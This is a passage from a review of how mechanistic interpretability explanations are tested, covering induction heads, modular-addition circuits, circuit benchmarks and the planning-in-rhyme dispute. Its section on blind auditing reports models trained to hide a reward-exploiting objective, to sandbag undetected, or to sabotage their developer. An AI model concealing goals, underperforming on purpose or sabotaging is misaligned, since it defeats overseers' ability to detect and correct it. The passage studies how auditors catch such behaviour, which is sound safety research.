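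"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six arguments that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, and acknowledges that some are stronger than others. Ablations gave strong causal evidence in small models without MLPs, but the evidence in large models was mostly correlational. One of the six arguments concerned plausibility. A head that matches identical words could, with small changes, match words of similar meaning, and could then help with translation or with recognising abstract patterns. Some heads in a larger model did behave this way, which supported the idea that the mechanism could do more than literal copying, but not that it accounted for most in-context learning.

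*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Todd and colleagues, proposed a rival mechanism. They recorded each attention head's average output on prompts with several examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and then patched it into prompts whose examples had been scrambled. A few heads made the correct answer much more likely. They added these heads' outputs together to form what they called a function vector. Inserting this vector into a new prompt without examples often caused the model to perform the task.

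In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction and for its contribution to function vectors, ablated the heads with the highest scores, and measured accuracy on tasks the model had to learn from a few examples in the prompt. Some heads scored highly on both measures, so removing the "induction heads" could also remove function-vector heads. To separate the two effects, they also ablated heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other.

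Performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads reduced it comparatively little. An earlier experiment that did not separate the two kinds of head could therefore have attributed to induction an effect produced by function-vector heads.

But the two papers measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier ordinary text becomes to predict as it goes on. Copying helps a lot with this, because names and phrases recur. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks such as completing "hot: cold, arrive: depart, big:". The answer, "small", appears nowhere in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it. Induction heads could be important for the first measure and much less so for the second. Yin and Steinhardt regard the difference in measures as one reason for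 the conflicting conclusions.

They also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. They suggest, tentatively, that learning to copy helps a network to learn the more complex mechanism. If so, induction heads could be an important cause of in-context learning during training but contribute little to it in the finished model. Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence for large models, that in-context learning improved suddenly as the heads formed, is consistent with either role.

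Other experiments support a more limited role for induction. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the 1% to 3% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour from two models, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%. They did not separate out function-vector heads, so removing those may have caused some of the drop. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht and colleagues distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Removing the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly, while the other heads were responsible for tasks such as translating a word. "Induction" in the broad sense used in 2022 therefore seems to cover at least two mechanisms that can work separately.

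Researchers had excellent reasons to believe that induction heads copy, and that finding held up. The claim that this mechanism explained most in-context learning failed for tasks learned from examples. The same reasons gave much weaker support to the idea that copying explained a wide range of other abilities, but the clarity of the small mechanism made the larger claim more attractive.

### When a mechanism deserves credit

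Mechanisms are still worth considering. A researcher who ignored plausibility would have to take every patching result equally seriously, including those that contradict the architecture. Researchers can also use a proposed mechanism to choose their next experiment, and the results can support the mechanism in a way that familiarity alone doesn't.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's fit with the data available when someone proposed it from its success on data that came later. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust them to accommodate an unwelcome result. They define a score

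hv(E) = log(probability of the data given explanation E) − complexity of E

and call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. For example, suppose an explanation takes 30 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰. Its score, using logarithms to base 2, is −20 − 30 = −50. Adding a 10-bit exception that improves the probability to 2⁻¹⁵ lowers the score to −55, so the exception isn't worth having. An exception of the same length that improves the probability to 2⁻⁵ raises the score to −45, which means the original explanation needed changing.

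The formula describes what went wrong with the chemical theory, whose defenders kept adding exceptions. But it is hard to use, because the length of an explanation depends on the language used to state it, and there is no agreed language for describing circuits. Scorzato explains the outcome of the biochemical dispute by a similar trade-off, but he can only rate the complexity of each assumption as small or medium.

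Olsson and colleagues tested a risky prediction by changing the architecture of their models. An ordinary one-layer model can't form an induction head, because the mechanism needs one head to act before another. They altered the attention calculation so that each position could also use information from the position before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. If induction heads caused the sudden improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show it too, and they did. In deeper models, the improvement came earlier than before. Someone who thought induction heads merely happened to form at the same time as the improvement would have had little reason to expect either result.

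A proposed mechanism can also deserve credit after some of its details prove wrong. Mitchell stated his theory as four postulates so that other researchers could try to refute them. Early experiments showed that he had guessed wrong about how many protons cross the membrane and even which way they move. He corrected these details but kept the four postulates, and the revised theory survived 17 years of tests in many laboratories. The correction would have looked like another convenient exception if the theory had made no further predictions that could fail.

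The mechanism earns credit only for what it predicted. The altered one-layer models are good evidence that induction causes the early improvement in predicting ordinary text. But the experiments on them did not test opposites or translation, the kinds of task on which the broader claim later faced problems.

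## Several mechanisms that fit the same network

Researchers often test a mechanism before anyone has thought of a rival that makes the same predictions. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The networks that learn it are tiny, and researchers can run them on every possible input, yet specialists still disagree about how they work.

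### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. It had to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. They proposed that the network treats each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers using a school trigonometric identity, and a matching one for sines:

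cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over its frequencies w. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 60 + 70, the correct answer is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores −1.97. Frequency 14 would not be enough by itself, because the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 there, against 1 for 17. The two scores are close because a difference of 8 turns the angle through 112/113 of a full circle. With all five frequencies, 25 scores only 1.40, and no wrong answer scores above 2.59.

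The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other depths and prime moduli. Their account does well on all four of Bechtel's tests: the effects are large; they recur in retrained networks; the weights, activations and ablations give consistent results; and the mechanism is definite enough to calculate with.

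### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock and described an alternative, the pizza, in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Both methods place the numbers *a* and *b* on a circle. The clock adds their angles, which requires multiplying a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because its weights can depend on one number and multiply information about the other.

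The pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. On a clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 6. Two 10s also add up to 8 on a clock, and their midpoint is at 10, directly opposite 4. All pairs that add up to 8 therefore have midpoints on the line through 4 and 10, and the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which an MLP computes easily. The two methods give these scores:

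clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the numbers move apart. On a twelve-hour clock, the right answer gets these scores:

| Pair adding up to 8 | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which is on every line, so the pizza method can't single out the right answer. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

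Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one network they fixed the attention weights, which prevented attention from multiplying. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have accepted it, because 75% is typical for a circuit.

They also found a test for which the two accounts predict different results. When they removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart, as the pizza account predicts. The accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the distance. As they made attention more variable, networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method. However, only about a third of their one-layer networks met their standard for arranging numbers in circles,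 so many networks may have used neither method.

### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more general method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. It must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, it must be in the set 4, 9 and 14 as well. Only 14 is in both sets, so the answer is 14. Mathematicians call each set a coset.

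Because 59 and 113 are prime, they can't be split up like this, but each frequency gives an approximate version. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, answers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron at this frequency tends to group 17 with 1, 9, 25 and 33. At frequency 35, neighbours differ by 42, which groups 17 with 46, 59, 88 and 101. Only 17 is in both groups. The groups in real networks are larger, so a network needs more frequencies, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

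McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons in networks of up to four layers with fitted waves, and the networks usually stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. With modulus 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. This is good evidence for the template. But both the clock and the pizza satisfy the template, so it is easier to fit than either and gives less detail about how a particular network computes the sum.

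In a later study by many of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these inputs lay in two dimensions, where the points formed the filled disc that the pizza account predicts. They would have formed a ring if the network had already added the angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

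This is a serious problem for the claim that attention adds the angles, but much of the earlier work still holds. The final scores can still follow the trigonometric formula if the MLP does the multiplying. The two networks' outputs also depend on distance in different ways, which still needs an explanation. The difference may come from what later weights do with the same disc.

Sometimes two algorithms seem different only because researchers have described them differently. An earlier study reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use every frequency, unlike networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traced this difference to the order in which the researchers listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from 3⁰. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means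 adding their exponents, and when the numbers are listed by exponent, the contrast with addition disappears.

### Explanations that support a proof

A similar dispute concerns networks trained to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and multiplying two elements means performing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) built on the trigonometric account, proposing that networks represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the clock combines two rotations.

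In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded that they use cosets. For example, if one operation moves the first object to second place, and the next moves whatever is in second place to third, the combination must move the first object to third. Only 24 of the 120 rearrangements do this, and a few more facts of this kind narrow the answer to one. McCracken and colleagues say that this result refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. They conjecture that their own template covers all groups but have not tested the many groups between simple cycles and full sets of rearrangements.

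Also in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to unify the matrix and coset accounts, and tested the result by using it to prove lower bounds on networks' accuracy. Running a small network on every input, which for modulus 113 means 12,769 pairs, proves how accurate it is but requires no understanding of it. A correct explanation should make a shorter proof possible, so the test is how much computation the explanation saves. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises both the clock and pizza studies on the same grounds, because they described what the MLP does only by evaluating it on every input.

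The trigonometric formula shows how this could work. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 for every pair, and a wrong answer's score depends only on its distance from the right one. The highest score at any of the 112 possible distances is 2.59. If someone could show from the weights that the network's scores, suitably rescaled, are always within 1.2 of the formula's, the right answer would score at least 3.8 and every wrong one at most 3.79, so the network would have to be right on all 12,769 pairs. Such a proof would be possible only if the formula described the network well.

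This is a stricter test than a faithfulness score, because the guarantee covers every input and the explanation has to contribute to the proof. But a failed proof does not refute an explanation, since the error estimate may be too cautious. A successful proof does not show that the explanation is unique, because a different one might lead to an equally short proof. The method has also had few trials. Gross and colleagues, whose work it follows, had applied it to small transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of several numbers.

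### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for as many good explanations of a network as they could find. They used networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

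They first searched as researchers do when they find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran the possible subnetworks with everything else removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these circuits, they looked for logical steps consistent with its neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They then started from an algorithm and looked for places where the network might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms, although they counted 56 that compute XOR. In tests using interventions like those in DAS, 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

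As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Unlike the circuits that vary between samples of prompts, these explanations all fit the same network perfectly on the same data.

XOR is an easy test to pass, since it has only four combinations of inputs. Fewer explanations might fit a network that has to do more, and training on up to four logical functions at once did reduce the counts. But the problem remained in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but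 think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the XOR experiment, the researchers matched steps to neurons in fairly simple ways. DAS is more flexible, because it can rotate the activations first, and a step can then correspond to any direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed this limit and allowed any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

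- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be assigned to the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces a unique activation, so a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its activation and assign it the value the algorithm would have computed. When the experimenter changes that value, the mapping can convert the new value into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The intervention therefore succeeds whether or not the network itself computes the value.

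The experiments showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice, even where the network cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the task about John and Mary and an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, they matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. When they allowed only linear mappings, as DAS does, the match in a model with 410 million parameters improved roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

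One remedy is to restrict the mapping to linear functions, but this is justified only if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do develop them. The lack of examples is only modest evidence for linear storage, because researchers mostly search with linear methods. Linear mappings can also mislead. Some matched the algorithm more accurately than the network performed the task, which suggests that the mappings had learned part of the task themselves, and even an intervention along a single direction can activate a dormant pathway.

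Another remedy is to test the mapping on inputs that differ from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it mostly failed, which a random split of the sentences would not have shown.

When many explanations fit because the method is too flexible, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations are allowed. When many fit because the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, it recommends more targeted interventions. Limiting DAS to linear maps reduces the method's flexibility, but it doesn't show which of two working pathways the network relies on.

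### Whether there has to be one answer

Several explanations can be true at once if they describe a network at different levels of detail. A network can follow the remainder template and also use midpoints, just as a person can travel by train and also by the 8.15 from Leeds. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B. The model added months with the same general circuit it used for ordinary sums, although researchers had expected it to use its special representations of months. The essay also argues that when researchers refer to "the" feature for a medical condition, they may be grouping several representations that differ slightly in content but play much the same role.

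This reply resolves some disputes, but not the ones about XOR. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level, and those explanations differed in the steps or in where the steps happen. The clock and the pizza also conflict if both are meant to describe the inputs to the same neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) maintain in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network has one ideal explanation for a given set of inputs. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard gives a good reason to prefer an account that gets the steps right over one that only predicts the output, and it supports the case against the clock. But someone has to decide what counts as a match, and any explanation will match if the mapping between its steps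 and the activations is flexible enough.

Others doubt that a unique explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities and make identical predictions. An explanation might likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours this view.

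The comparison with physics works only if the explanations make the same predictions in every case that matters, but explanations of networks often agree only on the cases someone has tried. The clock and pizza accounts both predict the right sums for an intact network, but only the pizza account predicts which sums will go wrong when the network loses all but one of its circles. Anyone planning to compress or edit the network would need to know which account is right.

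Usefulness is therefore a reasonable standard when people say what they want to use the explanation for and test it on that. When they can't yet test it, they can at least report the alternatives. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, recommends that researchers who infer mechanisms from scientific data describe those that remain compatible with the evidence and say what would rule each one out. Zhong and colleagues did something similar when they reported how well both formulas fitted the same network. The clock's fit of 75% is hard to judge by itself, but it is much less impressive beside the pizza's 99%.

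## Checks against networks whose mechanism is known

Zhong and colleagues could show how poorly the clock algorithm fitted only because they had thought of the pizza algorithm. Researchers who build a network to a known design don't have to think of every rival explanation, because they already know the mechanism. Cell biologists could not make a mitochondrion with an interior they had chosen and then check whether osmium and thin slicing showed it correctly.

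### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of the programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has two attention layers and two MLPs. The first MLP marks each "x" with a 1, the second attention layer averages these marks over the positions so far, and the other two layers do nothing.

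A circuit-finding method should therefore return the first MLP, the second attention layer and the connections they use, and leave out the idle layers.

Lindner and colleagues compare doing interpretability research without networks whose mechanism is known to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar object to point it at. But they regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, because these networks are unusually easy to interpret. Each variable has its own direction in the residual stream, and most of the weights are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024).

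Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network that counts "x" went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A compressed network for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seems to have stored each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled version used a separate direction for each position. Even this limited training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described it exactly.

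### Training a network to follow a design

Gupta and colleagues developed a way to train a network to follow a given design. They assign each step of the design to a part of the network. During training, they take a step's value from one input and patch it into the design's run on another, make the matching patch in the network, and penalise the network if its output differs from the design's. InterpBench contains 86 small networks trained this way, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the task about John and Mary.

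This training still allows parts with no assigned step to influence the answer, and in practice they did. Gupta and colleagues therefore patched those parts as well and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both checks gave perfect results on separate validation inputs. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

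Using the designs as an answer key still has a weakness, because patching misses parts that do the same thing on every input, like the gate in the invented network. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros (zero ablation), some parts outside the design affected the output. They note that this method is widely thought unreliable, but also that the designs may not describe these networks completely.

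Each method's score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. Guessing scores about 0.5. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them, and plain EAP did poorly. The sensitivities that EAP relies on were very small in the InterpBench networks, perhaps because the networks were trained to perfection. EAP's low score may therefore be due more to how the networks were made than to EAP itself.

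Testing a method on a known circuit also shows what kind of mistakes it makes. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), between 72% and 81% of the errors that three methods made on InterpBench were missed connections, and the rest were connections wrongly included. If this holds for other networks, a circuit found by these methods is more likely to be incomplete than full of irrelevant parts. Similarly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that no combination of method and metric recovered the whole published GPT-2 circuit for the John and Mary task.

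Even when a network's mechanism is known, researchers have to choose how to score the methods used to find it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) compared methods first on circuits of ten fixed sizes and then, where possible, at every cut-off. The ranking changed, and ACDC moved to the top.

### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for comparing methods on the same models and prompts. In its first part, which concerns circuits, a method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to the whole network. It then measures how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit size, so the ideal score is 0. Because nobody knows the true circuits in pretrained models, Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known circuit, as in InterpBench. The table shows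 some of their results on the John and Mary task.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

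Exact patching had the lowest distance on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. EAP with averages had nearly the best score on the known circuit but a poor one on GPT-2, partly because the benchmark tests circuits by resampling, which favours methods that resample too.

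The distance is a faithfulness score, and Geng and colleagues found that a worse circuit can score better on faithfulness than InterpBench's known one. Only the AUROC column measures whether a method finds the actual mechanism, and its scores come from a single small network.

Later work has mostly improved the distance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new circuit methods from three teams. Some combined several older methods, and others discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. The best reached a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2, but the published results include no scores for the new methods on the known circuit.

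MIB's second part tests whether a method can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Replacing that variable's value with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. This is a weaker check because the algorithm is only a hypothesis about the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, doesn't seem to carry the way schoolbooks teach. DAS is also trained on the same kind of score that MIB uses to evaluate it.

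### What calibration adds

Bechtel gave little weight to agreement that comes from calibrating a new technique against an old one. A network built with a known mechanism is a better standard than an older technique, because the right answer comes from the network's design and not from another fallible instrument. Checks against such networks mainly strengthen the test of agreement between methods. The earlier calculation about two methods relied on assumptions about how often each gives a false alarm and how many false alarms they share, but researchers can count both on built networks. They can also see what score a correct circuit gets, which makes the clarity of a new result easier to judge.

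A method tuned until it succeeds on InterpBench still gains little support from succeeding there, which is why MIB keeps a private set of test prompts. Liu and Chen's planted pathways serve the same purpose for interventions by showing which interventions succeeded through the wrong pathway.

### Blind auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system, and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). In another exercise in 2025, auditors who could only converse with the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed.

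These exercises test the whole investigation, including the investigators' judgement, so they are closer to replication than benchmarks are. If several teams independently reach the right answer, one team's habits can't explain the success. But the organisers know only what they trained the model to do, not which parts of the network do it. A successful audit therefore supports a claim about the model's behaviour, but supports a claim about a circuit only indirectly.

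People can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI investigators. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) solved the 2025 exercise 13% of the time. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or praising only researchers from Anthropic. They instilled the behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stricter method. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool,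 which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly with one kind of model. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but lowered it by three or four points on models given the stricter training. Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, a model biased against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs without them and in eight with them. Some tools that only generated text did better, with the bias found in 15 runs.

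Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and false accusations carry no penalty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included innocent models as a control. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two innocent ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two innocent models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. An audit that wrongly flagged 60% of innocent models would still have a 16% chance of clearing both.

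### Whether success carries over

The main objection to all these checks is that a mechanism someone has built may be cleaner than one a network learned by itself. InterpBench networks each perform one small algorithm, whereas a language model does thousands of things with the same parts. Planted behaviours usually come from brief extra training on a narrow topic, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training may leave unusually readable traces.

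Results already vary among built models. In AuditBench, average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that an interpretability method's performance on a planted behaviour varied greatly with the training method, mostly without a pattern that held across models and techniques. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes judging such models by their realism as well as by the planted behaviour. Its measures of realism correlated with how auditable the models were, although the correlation doesn't show that realism affected auditability.

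Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread code that calculates a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returned values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in only one of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

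In each of many such cases, an AI predictor received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe activations in words. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing exercises, but none improved the predictions here. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies.

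This is the most direct evidence for the objection, but the task changed along with the models. Auditors look for an unknown behaviour, while these predictors already knew the behaviour and had to work out its cause. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded patching and steering, because a predictor that could intervene might simply run the experiment. The result counts against tools that only read activations, but it doesn't show how well interventions transfer.

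Failure on built networks doesn't necessarily predict failure on other networks either. Exact patching failed on MIB's known circuit but did very well on GPT-2 by the faithfulness measure. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test and argue that a method that fails there will not work on large models, but EAP may have struggled on InterpBench because of how the benchmark's networks were trained.

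### Watching a mechanism form

Researchers can also save copies of a network throughout training to study how a mechanism that nobody built develops. This mostly strengthens the test of fit with a plausible mechanism, because it can show why a part exists. Biderman and colleagues describe neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of picture. These neurons seemed promising for understanding the networks, but later work found that they harmed performance, and further work found that they were left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it classifies pictures.

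An ability and a mechanism may appear at the same time by coincidence. Researchers can test this by changing when the mechanism forms. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and others on language models that suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax and later improved at grammar. By manipulating when the representation formed, the experimenters confirmed that it led to the improvement.

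Training history can't replace an ablation of the finished network, because the parts that matter early in training may not matter later. This happened with grammatical number in Pythia-1b, and perhaps with induction heads.

### Predicting a new intervention

A researcher can also write down what a new intervention will do before running it. As with Darwin's moth, a correct prediction strengthens the test of fit with a plausible mechanism only if rival accounts would have predicted something else. "Ablating these neurons will change the output" is a poor prediction to use, because ablating almost anything important changes the output.

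Yao and colleagues' account of Pythia-1b allows a better check. It holds that ten neurons detect plural subjects and that singular is the default. If the account is right, setting those neurons to the level they usually have on words that aren't nouns should make the model choose "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" and leave its choice after "The key to the cabinet" almost unchanged. If the neurons signalled both singular and plural, the model should get worse at choosing the verb in both sentences.

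Predictions of no effect matter as much as predictions of an effect. Karvonen and colleagues included edits that an AI investigator had thought promising but that changed the behaviour by at most 15 percentage points, so a predictor could not do well by always expecting a change.

A failed prediction can still be hard to interpret. Biderman and colleagues describe researchers who predicted that language models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. The first experiments showed no effect of order, but later ones with better methods supported the prediction. It was reasonable to keep testing the idea, but biochemists also had reasons to keep looking for their high-energy intermediate after each failure. A failure is harder to explain away if the researcher states beforehand how small an effect would count against the mechanism and checks that the experiment could detect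 a larger one.

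## The four tests applied to a dispute over planning in rhymed verse

To finish a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that makes sense and rhymes with the end of the first. It could choose that word only when it reaches the end of the line, which researchers call improvisation, or choose it before starting the line and write towards it, which they call planning. The finished couplet may look the same either way. Since March 2025, several groups have looked inside models to find out which happens, and their conclusions range from universal planning to no sign of planning.

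### The carrot and the rabbit

The dispute began with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. The researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, with features for the sound and the subject combining at the last moment to produce "rabbit".

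The line break between the two lines, which the model processes as a token, had an important role in the attribution graph. The graph came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. Features at "it" activated features for the rhyme sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Those features later made "rabbit" more likely as the final word.

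To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They did this at one position at a time and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break.

The features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the construction and wrote about "a powerful habit".

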